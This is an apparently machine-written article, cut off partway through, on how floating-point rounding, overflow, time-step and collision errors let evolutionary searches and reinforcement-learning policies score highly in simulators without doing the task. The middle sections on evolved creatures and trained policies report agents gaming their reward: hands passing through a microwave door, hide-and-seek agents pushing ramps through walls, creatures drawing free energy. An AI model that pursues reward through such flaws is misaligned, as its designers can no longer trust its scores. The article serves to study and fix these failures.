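# Floating-point error as a source of exploitable behaviour in neural networks and numerical simulators

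## Floating-point numbers and the errors they produce

Most computers use floating-point arithmetic to calculate with fractions and with very large or very small numbers. The format resembles scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. It can represent only finitely many numbers, so the computer rounds any other result to a nearby number that fits. This rounding makes nearly every step of a physics simulation or a neural network slightly inaccurate.

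Floating-point error is usually harmless, and numerical analysts have known since the 1960s how to bound it. It can do harm when a program searches through many candidates for a high score. Examples include evolutionary algorithms, gradient descent (the repeated small adjustments by which neural networks learn), and attackers' tools that look for inputs a classifier gets wrong. The computer calculates the scores in floating point too, so if an arithmetic error raises a candidate's score, the search keeps that candidate just as it would keep a better one.

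### Formats and spacing

A binary floating-point number consists of a sign, a significand (a fixed number of binary digits) and an exponent, which sets the power of two that multiplies the significand. The Facebook engineering blog post *Making floating point math highly efficient for AI hardware* shows how −1.625 is stored in a 16-bit format. In binary, 1.625 is 1.101 (1 + 1/2 + 1/8), and the exponent is 0. The computer stores a 1 for the minus sign, then the exponent plus 15, as 01111, then the digits after the point, as 1010000000. It leaves out the 1 before the point because every ordinary number in the format begins with 1.

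Most numbers cannot be stored exactly in floating point. Goldberg points out in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (1991) that the decimal 0.1 has an endless expansion in binary. The closest number with 24 significant binary digits is about 0.1000000015, so a program that starts from 0.1 at this precision has an error before it calculates anything.

Four formats matter most for simulators and neural networks. Their names give the total number of bits. The spacing, which is the gap between one floating-point number and the next, doubles at every power of two. For a number x in a format with p digits of precision, the spacing is 2^(⌊log₂|x|⌋ − p + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. *Floating-point arithmetic*, a survey by Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), gives this formula and the parameters of each format, which together determine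 the values below.

| Format | Binary digits of precision | Spacing just above 1 | Spacing at 1,000 | Largest finite number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| float32 | 24 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.000061 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 11 | 0.00098 | 0.5 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.0078 | 4 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

In bfloat16, the next number after 1,000 is 1,004. Such coarse formats exist because moving data takes more time than arithmetic, and one 128-bit transfer from memory carries eight 16-bit numbers but only two 64-bit ones. The bfloat16 format has fewer digits than float32 but about the same range. Boldo and colleagues trace that choice to experiments at Google, which suggested that training neural networks depends more on range than on precision. Formats have continued to get smaller. UW PLSE's *Taxonomy of Small Floating-Point Formats*, a post from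 the programming-languages group at the University of Washington, describes an industry specification with formats of 8, 6 and 4 bits.

### What happens in one operation, and in several

Almost all general-purpose processors follow a standard called IEEE 754, from the engineers' association of that name. The current version, IEEE (2019), requires each basic operation to behave as if the computer first found the exact result and then rounded it to fit. The default rule takes the nearest floating-point number. If two are equally near, it takes the one whose last binary digit is 0. The rounding error of one operation is thus at most half the spacing, and relative to the result it is at most 2 to the power −p. Numerical analysts write this as

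computed result = exact result × (1 + ε), with |ε| ≤ 2⁻ᵖ,

and most of their theory rests on it. For float64 the bound is about 10⁻¹⁶. For bfloat16 it is 0.4%. The formula holds as long as the result is neither too large nor too small for the format's normal range.

One rounding is harmless, then, at least in the wider formats. Larger errors come from combining operations.

Absorption is the loss of a small number when a program adds it to a much larger one. In float16, the nearest other values to 1,000 are 999.5 and 1,000.5, so 1,000 + 0.2 rounds to 1,000, and repeating the addition a million times doesn't change the result. A bfloat16 counter that goes up by 1 stops at 256, because 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, the nearest values bfloat16 can represent, and the tie rounds to 256.

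The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, a property called non-associativity. Adding 1,000, 0.2 and 0.2 from left to right in float16 gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.4, and 1,000.4 rounds to 1,000.5. Larger numbers widen the gap. In float32, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, while 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0.

Cancellation occurs when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers that already contain rounding errors. Goldberg's example keeps three significant digits and computes b² − 4ac for b = 3.34, a = 1.22 and c = 2.28. The exact answer is 0.0292, but b² rounds to 11.2 and 4ac to 11.1, so the computed answer is 0.1, more than three times too large. The subtraction itself is exact, but it removes the digits on which the two products agree, and most of what remains is error from the earlier multiplications. Sometimes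 a different formula avoids the problem. With the same three digits, 3.34² − 3.33² comes out as 0.1, while (3.34 − 3.33) × (3.34 + 3.33) gives the exact answer, 0.0667.

Overflow occurs when a result is too large for the format. Under the default rounding rule, floating-point arithmetic replaces the result with infinity, whereas many integer types wrap around to the other end of their range. Overflow can occur even when the final answer would fit. A float16 program that computes the long side of a right triangle with shorter sides 300 and 400 should return 500, but it first squares 300, gets 90,000, which is too large for float16, and ends with infinity. Later operations can also turn an infinity into a plausible finite number. Boldo and colleagues give the function x²/√(x³ + 1), which is close to √x for large x. At x = 2⁴⁰⁰ in float64, x³ overflows but x² does not, so the computer divides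 a finite number by infinity and returns 0 instead of about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. If a similar formula computed a penalty, a candidate could escape the penalty by making x enormous. Other operations, such as subtracting infinity from infinity, produce a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which then spreads through most later calculations. Some very small formats have no infinity and return their largest number instead.

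Underflow occurs when a result is too close to zero for the format's normal range. In float16 the smallest normal number is about 0.000061. Below that, the standard provides subnormal numbers, which are evenly spaced down to about 0.00000006 and have fewer significant digits the closer they are to zero. The square of 0.0001 is smaller than any of these, and float16 rounds it to 0.

### Flush to zero

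Subnormal numbers need extra circuitry, and some processors handle them with much slower routines. Many systems therefore offer a flush-to-zero setting, which replaces any result smaller in magnitude than the smallest positive normal number with 0. In float32, this leaves a gap between 0 and that number about eight million times wider than the spacing just above it.

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) gives an example of how the hole affects addition. If m is the smallest normal number, the true sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and 1m is 1.9m.

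- Start with 2.5m and −1.6m. Their sum, 0.9m, is below m, so the computer replaces it with 0. Adding 1m gives 1m.
- Start with −1.6m and 1m. Their sum, −0.6m, also becomes 0. Adding 2.5m gives 2.5m.

One order of addition returns about half the true sum, and the other returns a third too much. With subnormal numbers enabled, both orders give 1.9m because addition is exact in the subnormal range. The distributive law also fails near zero. If a is 0.4m, b is 0.5m and c is 1/m, then (a + b) × c is 0, while a × c + b × c is 0.9, provided the hardware flushes subnormal results to zero but not subnormal inputs. These errors are comparable in size to the correct results, and the same post reports a search that exploited them in linear networks.

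### Why the errors repeat

Rounding errors are repeatable, although they look random and analysts often treat them that way. *Exploiting Higher-Order Statistics for Robust Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (Bhola and Duraisamy, 2024) builds on earlier work that models them as independent random variables with an average of zero. This model is good at predicting the typical size of an accumulated error, but it does not describe what the hardware does. A processor that computes 1,000 + 0.2 in float16 always gives 1,000, on any machine that follows the standard. IEEE's stated aim is for results to be "identical, independent of implementation, given the same input data". A backup computer therefore offers no protection against this kind of error. *Floating-Point Training Module 1*, a set of lecture slides, describes a case in which a backup computer produced the same overflow as the first.

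For a fixed program on a fixed machine, the error is a function of the input. Some inputs round up and others round down, and each does so every time. William Kahan, who helped to design the standard, explained that few programmers can track down rounding errors because they are "invisible in a program's text" (Kahan, 2006). A programmer who reads a + b sees nothing wrong with it. A search procedure tries inputs and compares scores instead of reading the text, and a repeatable error affects those scores like any other feature of the problem.

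Each floating-point addition is repeatable, but a program that divides a long sum among whatever processor cores are free may add in a different order on each run and get a different result. Many compilers can also fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation with a single rounding, and then x·x − x·x may not equal 0. Boldo and colleagues complain that the makers of machine-learning chips often fail to document their arithmetic, so outsiders have to guess the rules from carefully designed tests. The Kulisch accumulator, a decades-old remedy for the ordering problem, is a register wide enough to hold a running sum without any rounding. According to Facebook's engineers, it can take more than 500 bits for 32-bit numbers, though it is practical for small formats.

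Stochastic rounding is designed to remove the regularity in rounding errors. It rounds a value up or down at random, with odds set by the value's distance from each neighbouring floating-point number, so that the average error is zero. In *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, Connolly, Higham and Mary note that it is increasingly used in deep learning, where it can make low-precision calculations succeed more often.

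### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic keeps the true answer inside known limits by replacing every number with a lower and an upper bound. The program rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the true value always stays within them. With three decimal digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, and three times that is the interval from 0.999 to 1.01, which contains 1. This method roughly doubles the running time, and its bounds are often much wider than necessary because simple interval arithmetic does not track where its numbers came from. If x lies between 0.333 and 0.334, then x − x is 0, but the method returns the interval from −0.001 to 0.001. Over a long calculation the bounds can become too wide to be useful. Where they stay narrow, they amount to a proof, and *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and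 colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers use them to show that no small change to an input can alter a network's answer.

### Four things called "floating-point error"

People use the phrase "floating-point error" for at least four problems, and the differences matter because each has its own cure.

Rounding error is the difference between an operation's exact result and the nearest number the format can store. More digits of precision reduce this error.

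Overflow and underflow occur when a result is too large or too close to zero for the format's range, so more digits alone do not prevent them. In float16, 300 × 300 overflows to infinity. bfloat16 has fewer digits but a wider range, so it returns 90,112 instead of the exact 90,000.

Time-step error arises because a simulator cannot follow motion continuously, so it advances in small steps and treats some quantities as constant within each one. Suppose a ball falls from rest for one second with gravity at 10 metres per second squared. It should fall 5 metres. A simple simulator that moves the ball at the speed it had at the start of each step makes it fall 4.5 metres with steps of a tenth of a second, and 4.75 metres with steps half as long. Perfect arithmetic would give the same wrong answers, because the error does not depend on the number format. Bhola and Duraisamy therefore list discretisation,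 the general name for this kind of approximation, separately from rounding. Time-step error is also the error most often mistaken for rounding in stories about evolved creatures that get energy from nowhere.

The remaining cases are bugs, which only a repair can remove. The first Pentium processors got certain divisions wrong because a lookup table lacked five entries. This was a fault in the floating-point hardware rather than a floating-point error in the sense used here, because the standard required a different answer.

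The categories can interact, which is one reason people confuse them. Shorter time steps reduce time-step error, but they also make each movement smaller, and a small enough movement is lost to absorption. In float16, an object at position 1,000 with a velocity of one metre per second advances correctly with steps of half a second, but stays where it is with steps of a tenth of a second.

### Numerical exploits

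Write the computed score of a candidate x as

computed score(x) = intended score(x) + error(x),

where the intended score is what the designer would get from exact arithmetic on the right equations. A search can see only the left-hand side. When it picks the highest computed score it is picking partly for a high intended score and partly for a large error in the candidate's favour. A numerical exploit is a solution whose high score depends on an error in the computation and disappears when someone removes the error.

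Suppose a simulated robot stands at position 1,000, stored in float16, where adjacent values near 1,000 are 0.5 apart. Its controller can divide 3 metres of travel into any number of equal steps, and the score is the change in the robot's stored position. In exact arithmetic every choice scores 3. In float16 a single step also scores 3, but ten steps of 0.3 score 5 because each rounds up to 0.5, and eleven steps score 5.5. Twelve steps of 0.25 score 0, because each ends halfway between two float16 values and rounds back to 1,000. A search for the highest score will therefore choose eleven steps, and the robot will appear to have covered nearly twice the distance it travelled. The same eleven steps score 3 to within a millimetre in float32, and would average 3 with stochastic rounding. Exploiting this error in float32 would take about 98,000 steps, each just over half the much finer spacing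 between float32 values.

The errors in this example need not favour high scores on average. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and their errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. A candidate drawn at random has an expected error of zero, but the highest-scoring of a thousand has an expected error of about 3.2 standard deviations in its favour, and the highest-scoring of a million about 4.9. A stronger search therefore inflates the winner's score more. Ordinary noise has the same effect, but a second measurement usually reveals it, whereas repeating a deterministic computation reproduces the same rounding error exactly.

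How useful an exploit is depends on how large the error is relative to the real differences between candidates. In float64, one rounding changes a result by about one part in 10¹⁶, which is too small to be much use unless something magnifies it, such as cancellation, a long accumulation, an overflow, or a threshold that turns a tiny difference into a pass or a fail. Errors in float16 and bfloat16 need much less magnification.

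Unstable calculations amplify small differences, so two machines that round the last digit differently produce very different results. These errors raise results as often as they lower them, and no candidate gains from them systematically. A program that gives different answers on two machines is unreliable, but the difference alone is not evidence that anything has exploited the errors.

The two can overlap. A search inside an unstable simulator will tend to pick candidates that the scatter happened to help, and their scores will fall when recomputed at higher precision. These are numerical exploits by the definition above, but shallow ones, because a slight change to the candidate is enough to lose the benefit. The robot's exploit is more robust because any step a little longer than 0.25 metres gains from the rounding, so a search can find the effect and build on it.

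## Free energy from time steps and collisions in physics simulators

Rounding alone made the float16 robot cover nearly twice its real distance. In the best-known stories of simulated creatures and robots that exploit their simulators, the gain comes from time steps and collision detection instead. A simulator advances in short steps and detects a collision only after two bodies overlap. Both shortcuts can create energy that has no source in the simulated world.

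### One step of a simulator

A typical simulator repeats the same cycle many times per simulated second:

1. It adds up the forces on each body, such as gravity, friction and the pull of motors or muscles.
2. It works out how those forces change each body's velocity and position during the step. This stage is called integration.
3. It checks whether any solid bodies now overlap.
4. It pushes overlapping bodies apart with corrective forces or sudden changes of velocity.

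Energy can enter during integration as a form of time-step error.

Energy can also enter when the simulator corrects an overlap between objects. Suppose a 1-kilogram ball falls towards the floor at 3 metres per second, and the simulator advances by a hundredth of a second at a time. The ball moves 3 centimetres per step, so if it starts a step 1 centimetre above the floor, it ends 2 centimetres below. A real ball would have slowed down as it pressed into the floor, but the simulated ball met no resistance during the step and still has its full speed. Many simulators then push the ball out with a stiff virtual spring. At a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, a spring compressed by 2 centimetres holds 2 joules, none of which came from the ball. The ball arrived with 4.5 joules and can leave with 6.5, at 3.6 metres per second, even if the simulator computes the rest of the bounce perfectly.

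Other simulators remove the whole overlap within one step. The bodies then separate at a speed of about d/h, where d is the depth of the overlap and h is the length of the step. With a 4-millisecond step, a 2-centimetre overlap pushes them apart at about 5 metres per second, however slowly they collided.

### The energy of a simulated spring

A weight on a spring shows how much energy integration can add. Let the mass and the stiffness both be 1, and let x be the weight's position and v its velocity. The force is −x, and the energy, ½(x² + v²), should stay constant. Explicit Euler, the simplest integration method, computes both updates from the values at the start of the step:

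new x = x + hv

new v = v − hx

When we square both lines and add them, the terms in xv cancel, which leaves

(new x)² + (new v)² = (1 + h²)(x² + v²).

Every step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + h². On a graph of velocity against position, the true motion follows a circle, but explicit Euler moves along a tangent and so always lands outside the circle. With h = 0.1, the energy grows by 1% per step, and after 100 steps (ten seconds, or about one and a half swings) the weight has 2.7 times its initial energy. Steps half as long still multiply the energy by 1.65 over the same ten seconds. A common test for such errors uses this dependence on step length.

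Rounding error is much smaller than the integration error. Each float32 operation is off by at most about 0.6 parts in 10 million. Even if every rounding in those 100 steps raised the energy, the total gain would be less than one part in 10,000, compared with 170% from the integration method. The two errors would be about equal per step only if h were around 0.0003.

Semi-implicit Euler, a small change to the integration method, stops the steady energy gain by updating the velocity first and then moving the weight at the new velocity. It needs no extra arithmetic and keeps the quantity x² + v² − hxv exactly constant, so the energy can fluctuate but cannot grow without limit. With h = 0.1 and a start from rest, the energy stays within about 5% of its original value for as long as the simulation runs.

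For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, explicit Euler multiplies the energy by 1 + h²k/m at each step of length h. Semi-implicit Euler keeps the energy bounded only while h√(k/m) is less than 2, so stiff springs and light bodies need shorter steps. With the contact spring from the earlier example, a 1-kilogram ball needs steps shorter than 0.02 seconds, and a 100-gram ball shorter than about 0.006 seconds.

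### Evolved creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims published a system that evolved virtual creatures built from blocks, including both their bodies and the networks that controlled their muscles. Each creature was scored on how well it swam, walked, jumped or followed a target. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which Sims co-authored, collects first-hand anecdotes from the field.

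According to their account, Sims's simulator first used an Euler method, which worked well for ordinary motion but accumulated errors when things moved fast. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the resulting free energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The spring formula may explain why fast twitching gained so much energy. With steps of a hundredth of a second, each explicit Euler step adds about 0.4% to the energy of a weight that swings once a second, and about 39% to the energy of one that swings ten times a second.

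The jumpers exploited a different fault, an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when it struck the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way. In real physics, the two parts push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so a creature cannot lift itself this way. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a four-minute video of the results, includes some outtakes of creatures that had found unexpected ways to cheat.

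The simulator that Sims described in print used a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method rather than a simple Euler one. This method calculates the forces several times per step, estimates its own error and adjusts the step size accordingly. The simulator also shortened any step that would have let two bodies overlap too deeply. This fits the later account, in which Euler came first, and means that the published design already contained a remedy for the twitching swimmers. Sims also warned that evolving creatures will inevitably exploit any bug that leaks energy, "or even round-off errors". The warning about rounding is reasonable, but neither of the two exploits that Lehman and colleagues report from this work depends on rounding.

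In a later case, the search changed the size of the error itself. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that set its time step by the number of cells. The simulator's design assumed that larger bodies were less stable, so it used shorter steps for them. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between collision checks, and the simulator pushed them out again. Robots that repeated this vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. Lehman and colleagues report that Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a minimum body size, and changed how the time step was calculated.

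All of these exploits depend on time-step or collision errors, not on rounding. A shorter time step would stop the soft robots from vibrating, but switching to float64 would not. The same collection also contains one case of faulty arithmetic, in which Robert Feldt's evolved aircraft brake overflowed a force calculation.

Some of Sims's other surprises involved no error in the physics. His first walkers evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, because falling gave them a high average speed. A perfect simulator would have scored them as highly, so the fault was in the scoring rule. Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

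### Trained policies and contact errors

Robotics researchers now run similar searches with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller, called a policy, by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists three kinds of contact error that a policy can learn to exploit: bodies that overlap, false impulses from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. The time step, the collision shapes, the solver's tolerance and the softness of the contacts determine which of these errors a policy can find.

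Overlaps are hard to avoid in a simulated hand because it touches an object at many points, and the force at one contact affects the others. *DeVI* (2026), a paper on hands that imitate videos, explains that simulators stop refining their estimate of the contact forces after a fixed number of rounds, which leaves some overlap. Other overlaps exist only on screen, because the detailed shapes displayed extend beyond the simpler shapes that the simulator uses for collisions.

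Bowen Baker and colleagues (2020) built a game of hide-and-seek between two teams of simulated agents in MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in robotics. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the seekers learned to climb over walls with ramps. The hiders then learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at an angle that forced it through the outer wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers also learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Only the ramp trick needed a contact error. Surfing would have worked even with a flawless contact solver, because the designers allowed agents to apply a force to themselves whether or not they stood on the ground.

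*DORA* (2025) describes robot hands trained in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors. In one task, a two-armed robot had to open a microwave and put a cube inside, but it often passed its hand straight through the door. The best version completed the task in 68.1% of attempts, which overstates how well it would do with a solid door. The researchers had not yet fixed the problem and planned to add a penalty for overlap to the reward.

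*Midas* (2022) provides weaker evidence. It compares a policy trained to put a peg in a hole in Bullet, a widely used physics engine, with one trained on the same task in its own simulator, which does not allow bodies to intersect. In Bullet, many successful attempts contained visible overlaps between the object and the container. But the policy trained without overlaps learned faster and succeeded more often, so overlaps did not make reward easier to get in that experiment. They may have been a by-product of the simulator that the policy never learned to use.

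Nobody knows how common such exploits are. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviews 113 methods for training robot hands, 54 of which use reinforcement learning in simulators that run on graphics processors. The papers that report how far a hand sinks into an object all measured it beforehand, on a planned pose or a recorded human movement, rather than in the physics simulation that produced the motion. Those figures would not reveal a policy that gained from overlaps during its run.

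### A contact error that lowers scores

A large contact error isn't necessarily an exploit. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) built SimuGuard, a tool that records every step of a simulated robot test and replays it exactly. In one test, a policy placed a can inside a basket and let go. In a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure.

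The physics engine, PhysX, had reported a deep overlap between the can and the thin wall of the basket, but in the cases the researchers traced, the two were typically 15 millimetres apart. The error came from a fixed threshold in the collision code. To find the closest points of two objects, PhysX builds triangles and rejects any that are too close to a straight line to be reliable. Version 5.3.1 rejects a triangle if the square of twice its area, with lengths in metres, is no more than 2⁻²³, the spacing of float32 numbers just above 1. Because this threshold ignores the scale of the objects, it also rejects small triangles that are far from a straight line, such as a right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres. The procedure can then stop early with the wrong points and report an overlap that does not exist.

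Among collision errors, this is about the closest to floating-point error, but it isn't a rounding error. The researchers replaced the constant with 2⁻⁴⁶, the value in later versions of PhysX, without changing the number format. All 20 false contacts they recomputed disappeared, and four real ones kept their depth.

The policies had not exploited the error either. On five tasks that involve thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained an ejection like the can's. The benchmark's scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, although no search had tuned them for a score. The error occasionally helped, since a can that flies up may land back in the basket. Nineteen successful attempts also contained an ejection, and ten of them failed when the researchers replayed them with a gentler correction. A policy trained for reward in this simulator could perhaps learn to exploit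 this, but Zhou and colleagues studied evaluation and report no policy that did.

### Fixes and their costs

A shorter time step is the obvious remedy, but it takes more computing time. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe facing this trade-off when they tried to rebuild Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and 2000. They used a commercial physics engine with steps of 0.05 seconds, and a run with 300 creatures per generation took four to eight hours. Some creatures evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve at that step, and their body parts flew apart in random directions. Halving the step would have roughly doubled the computation. Taylor and Massey instead counted the engine's warnings and stopped simulating any creature that produced too many or had already exploded. Without such a check, an explosion could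 earn a high score for distance travelled. They expected any evolutionary system of this kind to need similar checks, whichever engine it used.

Correcting overlaps more gently makes collisions less violent. Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 positions in the basket, nearly all of them with real overlaps, and PhysX threw it out in 91% of cases. Limiting the separation speed to 1 metre per second reduced that to 65%, and with a limit of 0.1 metres per second the can never flew out. MuJoCo, which spreads the correction over several steps by default, threw it out in 5% of cases. However, when the limit of 1 metre per second stayed on throughout new attempts, one policy's success rate at putting objects in a basket fell from 90% to 50%, because the limit also changed contacts that the task depends on.

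Repairing the faulty constant worked much better. On the five container tasks, the same policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, up from 89, and its results on 39 other tasks barely changed. But someone had to find the constant first, and the repair doesn't help when objects really do overlap. In a separate test, a heavy cube landed on a light one and sank 32 millimetres into it. PhysX threw the light cube out at 63 metres per second with either the faulty or the repaired constant.

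Simulators that rule out intersections avoid this problem. Zhou and colleagues ran the two cubes in one such simulator, Rigid IPC, and both came to rest. However, Abuelsamen quotes a comparison of contact methods which found that every existing method gives up some accuracy, robustness or efficiency.

Other researchers leave the simulator unchanged and alter what the policy learns from. *IndustReal* (2023), a project on robotic assembly, measures the deepest overlap in each training episode. If it exceeds 1 millimetre, the training update ignores the episode's reward. Below that limit, the reward is given less weight the deeper the overlap. In simulated tests, with 1,000 trials for each of five random seeds, this policy both avoided overlaps better and learned the task better than one trained without the rule. The method wastes the computing time spent on ignored episodes, and this waste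 would be high for a task in which nearly every early attempt involves a deep overlap.

Penalties are simpler but can also discourage legitimate behaviour. *Learning Reactive Dexterous Grasping via Hierarchical Task-Space RL Planning* (2026) describes a penalty for any contact between the robot's arm and the table, partly to keep numerical artefacts out of training. This also penalises touches that would be harmless on a real robot. *DeVI* instead penalises the power that the simulated hand uses, which discourages it from squeezing its way into an object. This presumably also discourages a firm grip when the task needs one.

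*ConCent* (2026) starts with one demonstration on a real robot and adjusts the simulated contact shapes until the simulator reproduces the object's motion. It then extracts the sequence of contacts and trains the policy to follow that sequence, so contacts that never occur in reality earn no reward. This gives the policy less freedom to discover a better way of doing the task than the one demonstrated.

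Tuning a simulator until the motion looks right can make its physics less realistic. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025), researchers ran a four-legged robot with an arm in two simulators. In MuJoCo, with a default contact setting, the robot's feet slid even while it stood still, and in Isaac Gym its heading oscillated. Changing MuJoCo's contact settings almost eliminated the sliding, and the robot seemed to follow its commands more smoothly. The researchers attributed the improvement to unrealistically strong grip rather than a better controller.

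## Rounding and overflow in simulated worlds

The twitching swimmers gained energy because the time step was too coarse, and they would have gained it even in exact arithmetic. In other simulations, the number format changes the outcome. The same creature can score differently depending on where it is in the simulated world, and a brake can pass its safety checks because its controller returned NaN ("not a number").

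### Distance from the origin

A simulator usually stores positions as coordinates measured from a fixed origin. The spacing between floating-point values grows with distance from that origin, even though the laws of physics do not depend on where the origin is. In float32, neighbouring values are about a ten-millionth of a metre apart near 1 metre, about a millimetre apart near 10,000 metres, and about 6 centimetres apart near 1,000,000 metres.

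Suppose a creature crawls away from the origin at 0.3 metres per second, and the simulator advances by a hundredth of a second at a time. The creature should move 3 millimetres per step. The simulator adds 3 millimetres to the stored coordinate and rounds the sum to the nearest float32 value, with these results:

| Starting coordinate | Spacing | Stored movement per step | Apparent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
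| 1,000 m | 0.061 mm | 2.99 mm | 0.299 m/s |
| 10,000 m | 0.98 mm | 2.93 mm | 0.293 m/s |
| 20,000 m | 1.95 mm | 3.91 mm | 0.391 m/s |
| 100,000 m | 7.81 mm | 0 mm | 0 m/s |

The creature's body and controller are the same in every row. At 20,000 metres it appears 30% faster than it is, because the distance it moves in each time step is rounded up, and at 100,000 metres it can't move at all. With shorter time steps, the problem occurs closer to the origin. If each step were a ten-thousandth of a second, the creature would already be stuck at 1,000 metres.

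In *Dealing with rounding error problems in evolutionary physical simulation*, Pilat, Suzuki and Arita (2012) simulated a simple virtual creature for a set number of time steps and scored it with a simple distance-based measure. Changing only the creature's initial position changed its score, and the differences became large when the evaluation was long.

### Why the differences grow

Position can affect a score through the rounding of each movement up or down, as in the table, or through contact with the ground, which can turn a tiny difference into a large one. A rounding error may put a foot a fraction of a micrometre lower, so that it touches the ground one time step earlier. The ground then pushes on the foot at a slightly different moment, the body tilts a little differently, and the next foot lands somewhere else.

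In a chaotic system, small differences grow roughly exponentially until they are as large as the motion. Suppose two copies of a creature differ by a ten-millionth of a metre, about the float32 spacing near 1 metre, and the difference doubles every half second. It reaches a centimetre after about 17 doublings, or 8 to 9 seconds, and a metre about 3 seconds later. The difference would barely affect a score taken after 2 seconds but could make one taken after 15 seconds meaningless.

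Float64 has 29 more binary digits of precision than float32, so it delays the divergence by 29 doublings, or 14.5 seconds in this example. The extra precision would be enough for a 15-second evaluation but not for a one-minute one.

Evolution can build on such a difference if creatures inherit their starting points, because selection can then favour a lucky starting point directly, just as the search favoured eleven steps for the float16 robot. If the simulator assigns starting points at random, the winner of each generation gets part of its score from luck, and its offspring lose that part when they start elsewhere. This slows evolution because the search keeps some worse creatures and discards some better ones.

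If every creature starts at the same fixed point, each gets the same score every time, but the rounding error remains, and evolution can adapt bodies and controllers to the rounding at that point. Moving the winner by a few metres would reveal this adaptation. Pilat and colleagues showed that the score is sensitive to position, which makes such exploitation possible. They tested one creature, so their result is evidence of instability rather than of an evolved exploit.

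To compensate for the coarse spacing, a simulator can store each creature's position relative to a nearby reference point, or use compensated summation, which keeps the part of each addition that rounding removed and adds it back at the next step. With compensated summation, the creature at 100,000 metres would stand still for some steps and jump 7.8 millimetres in others, but its average speed would be right. Neither method prevents two chaotic runs from drifting apart, but a researcher can reduce the effect on the scores by averaging each creature's score over several starting points. Ten starts take ten times as much computing and reduce the random part of the score by a factor of about three.

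### Errors at a threshold

Even a simulation that isn't chaotic can magnify a rounding error if it compares a number with a fixed limit. In *Is Your Model Susceptible to Floating-Point Errors?*, Izquierdo and Polhill (2006) describe the features that make a computer model especially vulnerable. They focus on small errors because these are the most likely to occur and can still greatly affect the result.

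For example, suppose a simulated trader earns 0.1 per round and buys a machine as soon as its savings reach 1. It should buy after ten rounds, but in float64, adding 0.1 ten times to zero gives about 0.9999999999999999, so it buys after eleven. A rival that earns 0.125 per round buys after eight rounds, as expected, because 0.125 is a power of two and its sums need no rounding. If traders with machines drive out those without, one lost round may decide who survives, and selection will then favour incomes whose rounded sums do not fall short of the price.

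Adding more digits doesn't reliably fix this, because the stored value of 0.1 is still slightly wrong and the sum can still fall on the wrong side of the limit. Counting money in whole tenths or cents avoids the error. Adding a tolerance to the comparison also helps, although a search may then find candidates that exploit the tolerance.

### Platforms that rise by rounding

Players of *Super Mario 64* have exploited a rounding error in the Wii version of the game. One level contains platforms that bob up and down over lava. The original console rounds to the nearest value, so the errors in a platform's height largely cancel. The Wii runs the game through an emulator, a program that imitates the original hardware. The emulator rounds towards zero when it converts certain results from float64 to float32. Because the platforms' heights are negative, this always rounds them up, and the platforms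 slowly rise.

At a height of −3,000 game units, the float32 spacing is about 0.00024 units, and rounding towards zero raises a platform by half of that per frame on average. At 30 frames per second, the platform would rise by roughly 300 units a day. Players who try to finish the game with as few jumps as possible leave the console running for about three days, until the platforms have carried Mario high enough to continue without pressing the jump button.

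This is a numerical exploit that works because the error always has the same sign, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps. With rounding to nearest, the error in a long sum of varied movements tends to grow only with the square root of the number of steps. After a million frames, it would typically be about a thousand times smaller than the one-sided error.

### The aircraft brake

The details of the most famous example of overflow in evolutionary computing are harder to establish. In the late 1990s Robert Feldt, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tried to evolve software for a brake that stops aircraft on a runway. He used genetic programming, which breeds small computer programs by combining parts of the best ones in each generation.

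*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes the task of braking an arriving aircraft. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program sets a new brake pressure for every 10 metres of cable. The program should stop the aircraft near a target distance and before 335 metres, without putting too much force on the cable or the hook and without decelerating the pilot at more than 2.8 g. The simulator adds a penalty for each failure, so a perfect program scores zero.

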